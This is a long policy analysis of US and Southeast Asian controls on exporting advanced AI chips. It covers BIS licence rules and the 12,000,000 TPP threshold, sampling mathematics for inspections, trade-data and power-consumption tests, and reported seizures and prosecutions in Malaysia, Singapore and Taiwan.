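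Companies now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose the five because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will decide each application individually, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian operator's chance of a licence may therefore depend partly on how well its government cooperates with American inspectors. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

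The licence requirement fills the first gap in the Johor trail, since a sale to a Malaysian-owned operator now requires an application that names the buyer. It also partly serves as a resale notice, because the operator needs BIS's permission before selling its servers to another Malaysian company. The operator can still move them to another of its own Malaysian sites without asking, because US rules count only a change of end user or end use as an in-country transfer.

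Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller reports the transactions every month. According to the National Law Review article, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product and its export classification, the TPP, the quantity and the date. This is much more than an invoice shows, but the report has a product code, which every H200 of the same type shares, and no serial number. The seller has until the first business day of the following month to file, so a server that leaves on 2 December may not appear in a report until early January. An inspector could use the report to plan a visit to the data centre, but it would come too late to stop the shipment.

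Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only entities the US government has approved in advance. A&O Shearman's account links this to a July 2026 rule that eased controls on the country, and adds that BIS will presume approval when a licence is necessary. In the Emirates, then, most of the checking happens when the US government approves the company, whereas in Malaysia it happens sale by sale. Approving companies in advance is quicker for large, repeated orders, but it depends more on later visits, because an approved company can change its owners or customers after BIS has vetted it.

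### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold

The rule's other main control applies to data centres in any foreign country. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS did not translate this figure into hardware, but the calculation is simple. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200:

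12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is 95 servers of eight chips each. The newer the chip, the fewer it takes, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) shows:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
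| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

For an inspector to apply the threshold, the inventory has to record the model of the chips as well as their number, because 300 chips could be well below the threshold or well above it depending on the model. The inventory also has to record who rents which chips, since the threshold counts only the computing power available to the companies the rule covers. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay under the threshold.

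Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting a single pool of chips between two buildings. The rule adds together "linked data centres", which share work over a network, even when the link is only digital. But if a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, 2,100 in total, on a plain reading none of the three would exceed the threshold. An inspector would have to compare all three customer lists to notice.

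The threshold also applies to capacity at a given moment, regardless of how long the customer uses it. At the speed assumed in the earlier billing example, a customer with 757 H100s would get about 10^25 operations in a year. Without exceeding the threshold, a customer could therefore reach the amount of training computation at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

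For a small data centre, an older rule may matter more. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that these words always covered a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. An operator that owned 100 H100s and rented 60 to a Chinese company would be far below 12,000,000 TPP but could still be in violation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". That doubt seems fair, because BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules. BIS still wants companies that broke the older rule, under its current reading, to report themselves.

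### Who owns the customer

Applying either test requires knowing who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. Under the November rule, the chip seller is the first party responsible for finding this out. The seller must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in China or the other covered places directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before going ahead, or BIS will presume that the seller knew of the prohibited use.

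BIS included control as well as ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. The rule also covers indirect service. If a Singapore company with no Chinese owners rents the chips to train a model for a company in Hangzhou, the computing power counts as supplied for the Hangzhou company. A seller may be able to find a customer's shareholders in a company register, but it can't find out there who the customer is training a model for. The best evidence is probably the contract between the two companies, which the data centre's operator may never have seen.

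These duties continue after delivery. An operator that starts serving covered companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought its chips lawfully years before, and the seller must warn it of this at the time of sale. Data centres that were already above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, is exempt, but anyone relying on the exemption must file details with BIS. The same chips could suggest products during the day and train a language model at night, so the reliability of the filing depends on the operator's usage logs.

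The rule thus creates records about customers, but it removes one of the few inventory requirements, the logs and twice-yearly reports of the Data Center Validated End-User scheme that BIS introduced in 2024. BIS split the scheme into a worldwide approval and a national one in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Operators with the worldwide approval had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and checking this required knowing where the chips were.

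The November rule abolished the scheme along with most of the Biden administration's wider licensing rule. The older validated end-user programme survives, and BIS could add similar inventory requirements to approvals under it or to ordinary licences. The immediate loss may be small if few operators had joined. But the scheme had a standard inventory report that BIS could have extended to other data centres. The monthly sales reports do not replace it, because they record chips as they arrive and do not show whether the chips are still there a year later.

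### Cost and traceability

BIS estimates that the paperwork takes very little time. It allows three minutes for an export filing and less than one for keeping the records for five years. It expected the January rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year, at 29.7 minutes each, and calculated the extra work as 28.3 hours in total, although 100 applications at that rate would take nearly 50 hours. Neither figure can include much of the real effort, such as arranging laboratory tests or asking a Chinese buyer for its list of remote users.

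Holland & Knight expects a "significant new compliance burden" from the November rule. That description is plausible, although law firms earn money from compliance work. A distributor that once needed only a delivery address must now collect a foreign data centre's customer checks, judge whether they are good enough and keep the evidence. A large company can spread that work over thousands of servers, while a reseller that handles ten a year may stop selling them. If small resellers left, shipments would pass through fewer companies and be easier to trace, but buyers would have fewer suppliers.

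Some of the burden falls on companies that have nothing to do with diversion. The rule makes it harder for foundries to treat certain advanced chips as uncontrolled when the designer is not approved or authorised. Holland & Knight point out that designers from Israel, among other countries, cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. BIS does learn more about who is having chips made, at a stage when few companies are involved, but the rule does not help inspectors find finished servers in Johor.

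Neither rule requires a record of the chips' serial numbers, which would be the cheapest improvement. At about $30,000 a chip, a server with eight H200s holds roughly $240,000 of processors. Paying a clerk $100 to spend an hour recording their serial numbers would add about 0.04% to that price. Ownership checks are still necessary, but they cost far more and their results are less certain. A list of serial numbers would make every later visit more useful, and BIS could require one in the monthly reports and as a condition of each licence. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

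## Choosing which shipments and sites to inspect

BIS logged a total of 2,988 end-use checks over the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. That is about 1,500 a year for all controlled goods in all countries, and a single large data centre can hold more AI servers than that. BIS could inspect everything in a narrow category, choose targets at random, or pick those that look most likely to involve diversion.

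### Inspecting everything

The United States tried to inspect everything in the late 1990s, when it was worried about supercomputers. In 1996 it had stopped requiring licences for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian buyers, and left exporters to judge whether a buyer was military. The next year, companies shipped several of these computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China.

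Congress responded with section 1213 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. It required the Commerce Department to verify, after delivery, every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that left the United States for any of about 50 countries on or after 18 November 1997, with or without a licence. MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, was the official measure of speed at the time. GAO examined the first year's results:

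| Destination | Computers exported | Computers verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China accounts for most of the shortfall. Its government did not allow these visits until June 1998, when it reached a non-binding arrangement with the United States. By then exporters had shipped 105 of the computers. They later shipped another 82 without the Chinese end-user certificate needed for a visit, because US rules did not require one until February 1999. Elsewhere the Commerce Department verified 103 of 199 computers, and the law set no deadline for checking the rest.

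The department usually sent two agents abroad for two or three weeks at a time. They recorded each computer's serial number, asked who had remote access to it and looked for signs of military use. All 104 completed checks were favourable, but in an unfinished one, officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. GAO had already judged in 1998 that the way the government carried out such checks reduced their value.

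The Commerce Department complained that the law took staff away from investigations and would soon be impossible to carry out, because computers were becoming faster and cheaper. GAO was not convinced, since the department could not name any other check it had dropped or say when the work would become impossible. But the department was probably right that the law was becoming harder to carry out. The licence threshold for countries of concern later rose to 28,000 MTOPS. In guidance archived in 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked exporters for post-shipment reports only above 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the speed at which Congress had required a visit.

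GAO also came to consider monitoring individual machines ineffective, because a country could link many slower, uncontrolled computers into a faster system. By 2003, the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* listed repeal of the 1998 law among the issues for Congress.

A cheaper requirement in the same law worked better. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above the threshold, and government agencies had ten days to object. Between February 1998 and March 1999, the agencies reviewed 938 notices and demanded a licence application for 101. They refused six applications and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked those sales. This paper review therefore stopped 85 exports, at least temporarily, while the visits exposed two suspicious ones. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some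 of the blocked buyers may have been harmless, but officials were able to review every notice, which they could not do with visits to every computer.

A law that required a separate visit for each AI server would fail sooner, because one order can contain thousands. A yearly visit to each site is more realistic. Two inspectors who visited three sites a week could see all 55 of Malaysia's working data centres in less than five months. They would have time to look at only some of the servers at each site, so they would still need a way to choose which ones.

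### Inspecting at random

Inspectors can catch a large fraud without checking every server. Suppose a hall in Johor should hold 2,000 servers, and 200 of them are missing or fake. An inspector who picks one at random has a 90% chance of picking a genuine server. The chance that two picks are both genuine is about 81%, and it keeps falling with each further pick. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad server, the inspector needs to check roughly:

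servers to check ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

N is the number of servers that should be in the hall, D is the number missing or fake, and 0.05 is the accepted risk of finding none of them. With 200 missing or fake servers, the formula gives 28.3, so the inspector has to check 29. With 20, it gives 276.9, which rounds up to 277. If each check takes five minutes, the smaller sample takes about two and a half hours and the larger one about 23 hours. Checking the whole hall would take about a month of working days.

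These figures assume that the inspector recognises every fake. Suppose instead that all 200 bad servers are fakes and that a check exposes a fake only half the time. Each pick now has a 5% chance of exposing one, down from 10%:

0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The inspector now needs 59 checks, roughly double. The table applies the same reasoning to smaller frauds.

| Bad servers in a hall of 2,000 | Checks needed if the inspector recognises every fake | Checks needed if the inspector recognises half |
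|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29 | 59 |
| 20 | 277 | About 555 |
| 2 | 1,553 | Impossible; checking all 2,000 gives 75% |
| 1 | 1,900 | Impossible; checking all 2,000 gives 50% |

Random checks are therefore a poor way to find a single missing server, and an average shipment in the C4ADS study would have contained about one. They are better suited to catching a buyer who has sent a large part of an order elsewhere.

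The calculation for fakes that an inspector recognises half the time also assumes that the chance of recognising each one is independent of the others. If the same people made all the fakes, an inspector might recognise all of them or none, and checking more servers would not help someone who recognises none. Someone who only read the labels on the dummy servers in the Super Micro case could have checked every one and found nothing wrong. Switching on a few servers would usually be a better use of the extra time than reading more labels.

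The list from which an inspector draws the sample also affects what the inspection can find. An inspector who picks racks at random in the hall can find fakes but not missing servers. To find missing servers, the inspector has to draw serial numbers from the delivery records and ask the operator to show each machine. If the only list is the operator's own, a dishonest operator can leave the missing servers off it.

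If all 29 servers in a well-chosen sample are present and genuine, the inspector can be 95% confident only that fewer than 200 of the 2,000 are bad. A smuggler who had removed 100 would still have a better than one in five chance of passing the inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a version that requires no visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry and ask the holders to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country first. Embassy staff would check each chip for swapped labels or signs that it is a replica, then return it. BIS could lend the data centre a replacement in the meantime.

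The two researchers argue that this would be a small burden, because data centres already replace broken chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a hall of 2,000 servers with eight chips each would replace about 72 chips a year. Requests for 29 chips would add 40% to that work. This is more than the small fraction the researchers expect, but it affects fewer than one chip in 500. Spreading the requests across a whole country would lighten the burden, but BIS would learn less about any one hall. The proposal also depends on a registry that does not yet exist.

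### Following the trade records

Inspectors can do much better than chance if they have some idea of where to look. They can get this from trade-data analysis, which means searching customs records, contracts and company registers for suspicious patterns. The C4ADS study of September 2026 combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. It traced the 50 diverted shipments through the trade data and the university purchases through procurement contracts.

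C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) adds that these contracts often covered many products from several vendors, so an American official would struggle to notice the chips. The sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. For example, a research institute under China's industry ministry bought four restricted A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Buyers in at least six cities made such purchases, so the practice does not seem confined to one area.

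The customs records contain other clues. Two companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, dominated the Hong Kong side of the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Profit New traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight cost or insurance, and their declared values were suspiciously round. If the $8.7 million is part of the $13.4 million total, most of the other shipments were much smaller than the average suggests.

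An earlier investigation, All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets NVIDIA GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), describes consignments of eight and 16 A100s that a Vietnamese company called Etron sent to ELB in July and October 2024. The investigators linked Etron to a Chinese company of the same name, and cited a press article that described ELB as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, a manufacturer listed in Shanghai. If both links are right, the chips moved between companies in the same group. An inspector with only the shipping papers would see a sale from a Vietnamese company to one in Hong Kong, and would need company registers to discover the connection.

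None of these signs proves diversion by itself. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so a company may have a good reason to ship chips there. Outsiders cannot easily check the conclusions, because C4ADS provides the underlying records only on request. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government supplies most of C4ADS's funding, which is a reason to want the records, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

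The more serious limit is how much the method misses. At about $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 450 chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is wide because the estimate is based partly on indictments and press investigations. Even the lowest figure is more than 600 times what C4ADS traced through customs records. A search for A100s does not find chips that a smuggler declared as "computer parts". The records are useful for finding companies to investigate, but they reveal little about the total amount of smuggling.

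### The power test

AI servers use so much electricity that an inspector can check a buyer's story without seeing any of them:

power needed = number of servers × rated power per server × allowance for cooling

A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment might add 30%. The Johor hall with 2,000 servers would therefore need about 26 megawatts. If the building's grid connection supplies only 10 megawatts, it can run about 770 of the servers at full power, and the operator has to explain where the other 1,230 are.

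According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, a Bangkok company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, and US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the company lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space to host them. The 100-megawatt figure is plausible. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* gives a price of about $170 million for 750 servers in another case, or $227,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers, which would draw 110 megawatts before cooling.

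Nvidia disputed the officials' reasoning, saying that a start-up's growth plan was not a warning sign and that a company could use its servers to raise money for data-centre space. This is a fair objection to treating a shortage of power as proof of smuggling, because an honest buyer might order servers a year before its building is ready. But that buyer would have the servers in a warehouse and could show them to an inspector, so a shortage of power is a good reason to ask for a visit before approving the next order.

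The test is less useful when a site has enough electricity, since the site may be using it for different servers, or for none. Meter readings are better evidence than the size of the grid connection because they show what the building actually uses. But idle servers use less power than busy ones, and this variation hides small diversions. In the Johor hall, 200 missing servers would reduce maximum demand by 10%, which a meter might reveal, while 20 would reduce it by only 1%.

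An analyst can apply the same test to a whole country. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of working AI data centres, so chip imports that needed much more power than that would be suspicious. The analyst would have to use delivery records, because invoices do not reliably show where the chips are.

### How BIS chooses

BIS specialists select checks by judging risk. A May 2026 inspector general's audit examined how they did this for checks related to Russia and Belarus. The audit did not examine AI chips, but BIS uses the same procedure and computer system for other goods.

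The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who made the selections, and their supervisors. They reviewed 157 of the 676 checks: all 38 that BIS had rated unfavourable, all 94 rated unverified, and 25 of the 544 rated favourable. The auditors chose those 25 by judgment, so they are weak evidence about favourable checks in general.

BIS had a document setting out its priorities, but most of the specialists did not mention using it, and one was unaware of it. One specialist searched transactions from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment or kept records of the analysis behind a selection. They had to work through millions of shipping records, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack", and they used manual searches and spreadsheets because their system could not combine data from different sources or propose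 targets.

The records of finished checks were also poor. In 111 of the 157 cases, or 71%, the system lacked shipping papers or evidence from the visit. Specialists later found documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the inspector's report of the trip. Missing records make later selections worse, because a past visit is one of the best guides to whether to inspect a company again.

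BIS keeps an internal watch list so that licence applications from suspicious companies get more attention. Specialists should have added the companies in all 94 unverified checks within days. They never added 15 of them, added another 19 only after the auditors asked, and in one case took 706 days. BIS policy also requires an investigative lead for each unfavourable check, but seven of the 38 unfavourable checks did not produce one.

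The inspector general had reported similar problems in 2020, and BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced covered only how to enter data, not how to choose a shipment. In 2026 BIS accepted four of the six new recommendations and said it was already working on automated tools, subject to funding. It refused to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would be arbitrary and would push inspectors to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks.

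BIS also objected to the auditors' finding that it checks less than 1% of exported items. Most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or harmless, and at the time it had only 11 export control officers abroad. The objection is reasonable, because goods such as soybeans don't need inspection and the percentage is a poor measure of how many AI chip shipments are checked.

BIS's other defence was weaker. It said that nearly 20% of the checks had unfavourable outcomes, and took this as evidence that they were effective. But only 38 of the 676 checks (5.6%) were rated unfavourable. The share reaches 19.5% only if it includes the 94 unverified checks, which were inconclusive.

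The share of checks with unfavourable results rose from 2 of 174 in 2022 to 36 of 502 in 2023. BIS may have become better at choosing what to check, or there may have been more diversion to find as sanctions on Russia took effect. To tell which, BIS would need to know how often checks on randomly chosen shipments would have found a problem.

### Mixing risk and chance

If BIS inspected only shipments and sites that looked risky, smugglers would try to make theirs look safe. They can learn much of what BIS looks for from its published warning signs, and more from noticing which shipments it questions. In the 1990s, some exporters cancelled their licence applications and legally sold computers below 2,000 MTOPS instead. Smugglers can adjust in the same way. Owners of Hong Kong companies named in a public report can close them and open new ones. Smugglers can also avoid round numbers on invoices,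 since $268,413 looks less suspicious than $300,000.

Smugglers can also route shipments through other countries. India was on one of the routes C4ADS traced but is not one of the five countries in the November 2026 licence rule. Choosing by country also hurts honest buyers. After BIS issued the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop all server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

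Risk-based selection can also reinforce its own mistakes. If BIS visits only small resellers, it will find diversion only among them, and its records will make them look like the problem even if a large, respectable data centre is reselling servers too.

Suppose BIS can make 100 visits a year to 1,000 sites, of which 100 look suspicious. If it visits only those 100, a smuggler at any other site has no risk of a visit. If it instead makes 20 of its visits each year to sites chosen at random from the other 900, each of the 900 has about a 2.2% chance of a visit in any year and an 11% chance over five years, but 20 suspicious sites go unvisited each year.

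A 2.2% chance of a visit would not deter many people. Even if any visit was certain to catch him, a smuggler who cared only about money would stop only if getting caught cost at least 44 times what a successful year would earn. The random visits would be more useful for showing BIS what it was missing. If 20 random visits found no diversion, BIS could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the ordinary-looking sites were involved in it. After 100 such visits over five years, still with no diversion found, that limit would fall to about 3%. If the random visits found diversion nearly as often as the visits to suspicious sites did, BIS would know that its warning signs were not working.

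Choices made by eight specialists with different methods cannot replace a random draw, even if they are hard to predict. Nobody knows how likely the specialists were to pick any given shipment, so BIS cannot use the results to estimate how much diversion it misses. A random draw also gives a company or host government less reason to feel singled out, and when BIS visits a site because of an employee's tip, the existence of random visits helps hide the informant.

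BIS could also use cheap checks widely and save expensive ones for cases that need them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest monitoring the location of all chips remotely, occasionally confirming the results by video, and visiting the site when the risk is high or something looks wrong. The power test could be part of the same system, since a seller can do the calculation before every large order.

These methods all work best on sites that BIS already knows about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspected the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared, and missed a secret weapons programme. It later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. Similarly, a random draw from a list of licensed data centres would never select an unregistered warehouse full of servers. BIS would first have to learn that the warehouse existed, perhaps from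 customs records, an unexplained rise in electricity use or someone who worked there.

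## Checking cargo at ports and airports

An AI server that isn't in any register still has to cross a border to reach China, and customs officers can open its crate on the way. They can't do this for every crate at a busy airport, so they have to choose which to open, based mostly on information the shipper supplied.

### How officers come to open a crate

Airlines and freight forwarders usually send customs an electronic list of the cargo before the aircraft lands. The list gives the sender, the recipient, the number of packages, their weight and a short description. Officers compare it with past shipments and with the names of suspicious companies. A smuggler can get past both checks by using a new company and a dull description such as "computer components".

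Tariff codes, which customs services use to classify goods, are of limited help in identifying AI chips. AI servers share heading 8471 with laptops and tablets, while AI chips shipped separately come under heading 8473 with other computer parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of goods under heading 8471 to Malaysia in March 2025. If these had all been AI servers at $200,000 each, there would have been about 9,400 of them. The real number was lower because the total includes laptops, but the code can't be used to tell how much lower.

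Weight and value can expose a false description. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kilograms, whereas most computer components are small and light, so a single heavy item with that label deserves a look. Officers can also work out:

price per kilogram = declared value ÷ weight

A $400,000 AI server is worth about $3,100 a kilogram, compared with $500 for a two-kilogram laptop priced at $1,000 and $50,000 for a 100-gram processor priced at $5,000. The server's true price would therefore not look too high for a box of components. If a smuggler declares $20,000 instead, the figure falls to about $150 a kilogram, which is low for electronics, and the declared value may not match the insurance.

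A tip-off from an employee, a competitor or another government can identify a crate that all of these comparisons would miss.

Officers can then X-ray the crate, which is quicker than unpacking it. The image can show that a box of "cables" contains a large metal chassis, but it can't show the model of the chips inside. To identify the chips, someone has to open the crate and read the labels, which may also be false. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Houston allege a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings on equipment with the name of a nonexistent company, SANDKYAN. An officer who suspects relabeling may need an engineer to examine the hardware or switch it on.

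The last step is to check whether the shipment needs a permit and has one. Malaysia's export forms include a field for goods under its strategic trade law, and officers can ask for technical specifications if they doubt the answer. But the *FAQ* from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry says customs will let the export go ahead while the authorities evaluate the goods. This would be a serious mistake for an AI server, which could be in China by the time the ministry decided it needed a permit. Officers with stronger grounds for suspicion can seize the goods instead.

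### Free-trade zones and transit cargo

A free-trade zone is an area, often next to a port or airport, where companies can land, store and forward goods without formally importing them. A company can fly a server into Kuala Lumpur, store it in a warehouse there for a week and fly it out again without filing an import declaration or paying duty. Customs officers usually examine goods when importers declare them or pay duty, and they have little revenue to protect when no duty is due.

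Transit also makes it easier to disguise a shipment, because the first set of papers can list Malaysia as the destination and the same crates can then be sent somewhere else under a second set with a new description.

Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* covers goods "in transit" whether or not anyone unloads them, and excludes only foreign ships, aircraft and vehicles passing through under international law. The regulations exempt many of these goods. According to MITI, a listed strategic item usually needs no permit if it goes straight into a free commercial zone, stays there and leaves the country within 30 days. The exemption does not apply to AI chips, which Malaysia controls as "unlisted items" under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act.

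### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview that the United States had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering it, Fortune reported in 2025. On 14 July 2025, the trade ministry announced that moving high-performance US AI chips out of or through Malaysia would require a permit, effective immediately (MITI, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025).

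The announcement sounds broader than the law. Section 12 requires anyone exporting or transiting an unlisted item to give 30 days' advance notice if they know or reasonably suspect that it will be misused or go to a "restricted activity". The 2010 bill defines a restricted activity as one that supports weapons of mass destruction, or a transaction with someone engaged in one. Training a commercial language model in Hangzhou isn't obviously a restricted activity. A defendant could therefore admit sending servers to China without a permit and still argue that section 12 did not apply.

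Under the ministry's guidance, the duty also arises when the authorities notify an exporter, and the ministry issued a formal directive on AI chips the same day as the announcement. That directive may have triggered the duty, but a Malaysian court would have to decide whether a general directive counts as notice to every exporter.

Malaysia called section 12 a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to its Strategic Items List. Listing them would remove the need to prove what the exporter suspected, but it could create a new gap. The free-zone exemption covers listed items unless they also appear in a separate schedule, and the version of that schedule in the ministry's guidance includes no computers or electronics for civilian use. If Malaysia listed AI chips without changing the schedule, a smuggler could send them through the airport's free zone within 30 days without a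 permit.

A permit application normally includes a statement from the end user and the product's technical specifications. The ministry aims to decide within five working days of receiving complete papers. It can refuse if the country that supplied the goods requires its own approval and has not given it, so it could refuse a Malaysian permit to a reseller in Johor who lacked an American licence from BIS to send H200s to Hong Kong.

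Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, so none of this controls chips on their way in. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and said he had asked the United States for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Customs officers can stop a server from leaving without knowing when it arrived, but they could use a list of arrivals to see which companies should still have servers. A company that started shipping heavy "components" soon after receiving servers would stand out. Malaysia is also reviewing whether companies lawfully re-exported chips that arrived earlier, as its deputy trade minister said in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

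### The seizures of June and October 2026

Malaysian customs has announced two large seizures in the free zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport.

| | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Declared contents | "Computer components" | "Electronic components" |
| Estimated value | RM52.9 million (about $13 million) | RM49.5 million (about $12.1 million) |
| Value per server | About $180,000 | About $400,000 |
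| Stated route | To another Asian country | From one Asian country to another |

In June, an enforcement team inspected a warehouse and found AI servers, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). Customs officials believed that a syndicate was sending the servers through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on exporting them to their final destination. Customs officials summoned the freight forwarder and opened an investigation.

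At the same press conference, officials described a separate seizure of 4,760 vape cartridges that they suspected of containing methamphetamine. The sender had hidden them in computer casings and declared them as computer spare parts. Customs officers therefore have a reason unrelated to AI to open boxes with that label, and a smuggler who declares AI chips as spare parts may attract officers looking for drugs.

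Customs suspects the same network was behind both server shipments. The airport's customs director linked the network to at least five cases worth more than RM100 million in total, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. The June and October seizures add up to RM102.4 million, so the other cases were probably small, unless the total was well above RM100 million.

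The October servers were worth more than twice as much each as the June servers. They may have held newer chips, or customs may have valued the two shipments differently. Officials could settle the question by naming the model, but they have not. They also declined to say where the chips were made or where they were going, according to CNA's *Malaysian customs foil US$13 million AI chip smuggling bid* on the June case and NDTV's *Malaysia Seizes AI Chips Worth $12 Million At Airport* on the October one. Origin could matter in court, because Malaysia's announcement covered only chips of US origin. China is the likely destination, but customs has not confirmed it.

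Officials have not explained what led them to the warehouses. If software picked out the June shipment by its weight or route, customs could use the same method on others, but if an informer named the warehouse, the seizure is little evidence of how well officers can find the next one. AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips* reported no arrests by 28 October, so the claim that one network organised all five shipments remains a suspicion.

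At eight chips each, the 102 servers would have held 816 chips. Even if all were B300s, their combined computing power would be less than 0.5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025. The comparison is loose because the seizures came after the period the estimate covers.

### The cases in Singapore and Taiwan

Cargo inspections can miss lies about who will use the chips. In early 2025, Singapore police arrested several people after an anonymous tip-off, according to *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025). Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The authorities suspected that the buyers had lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers. An officer who opened one of the crates might have found exactly the servers described in the shipping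 papers.

Singapore charged three men with fraud over transactions worth about $390 million, according to Fortune. That is roughly 16 times the value of the two Malaysian seizures. Portfolio's *Nvidia-botrány* (2025) describes the charges as concerning statements in 2024 that the buyers would not pass the servers to anyone except the authorised end users. Singapore said it was acting under its own law, not at another country's request. A fraud charge is useful here because prosecutors must prove that the men deceived the suppliers but may not have to prove where the servers went.

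They might have struggled to prove that. In March 2025, Singapore's law minister said he did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination, and Malaysia's trade minister said his government did not know where the servers were. No court had ruled on the charges then. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Singapore said in November 2026 it had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. It is unclear whether that investigation and the fraud case concern the same servers.

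Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. At eight chips each, the 74 servers would hold 592 B300s. That is more than two and a half times the number at which a foreign data centre serving Chinese companies would need a licence under the November 2026 rule. EconoTimes reported the indictment on 1 December but did not report a verdict.

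### Tracking devices

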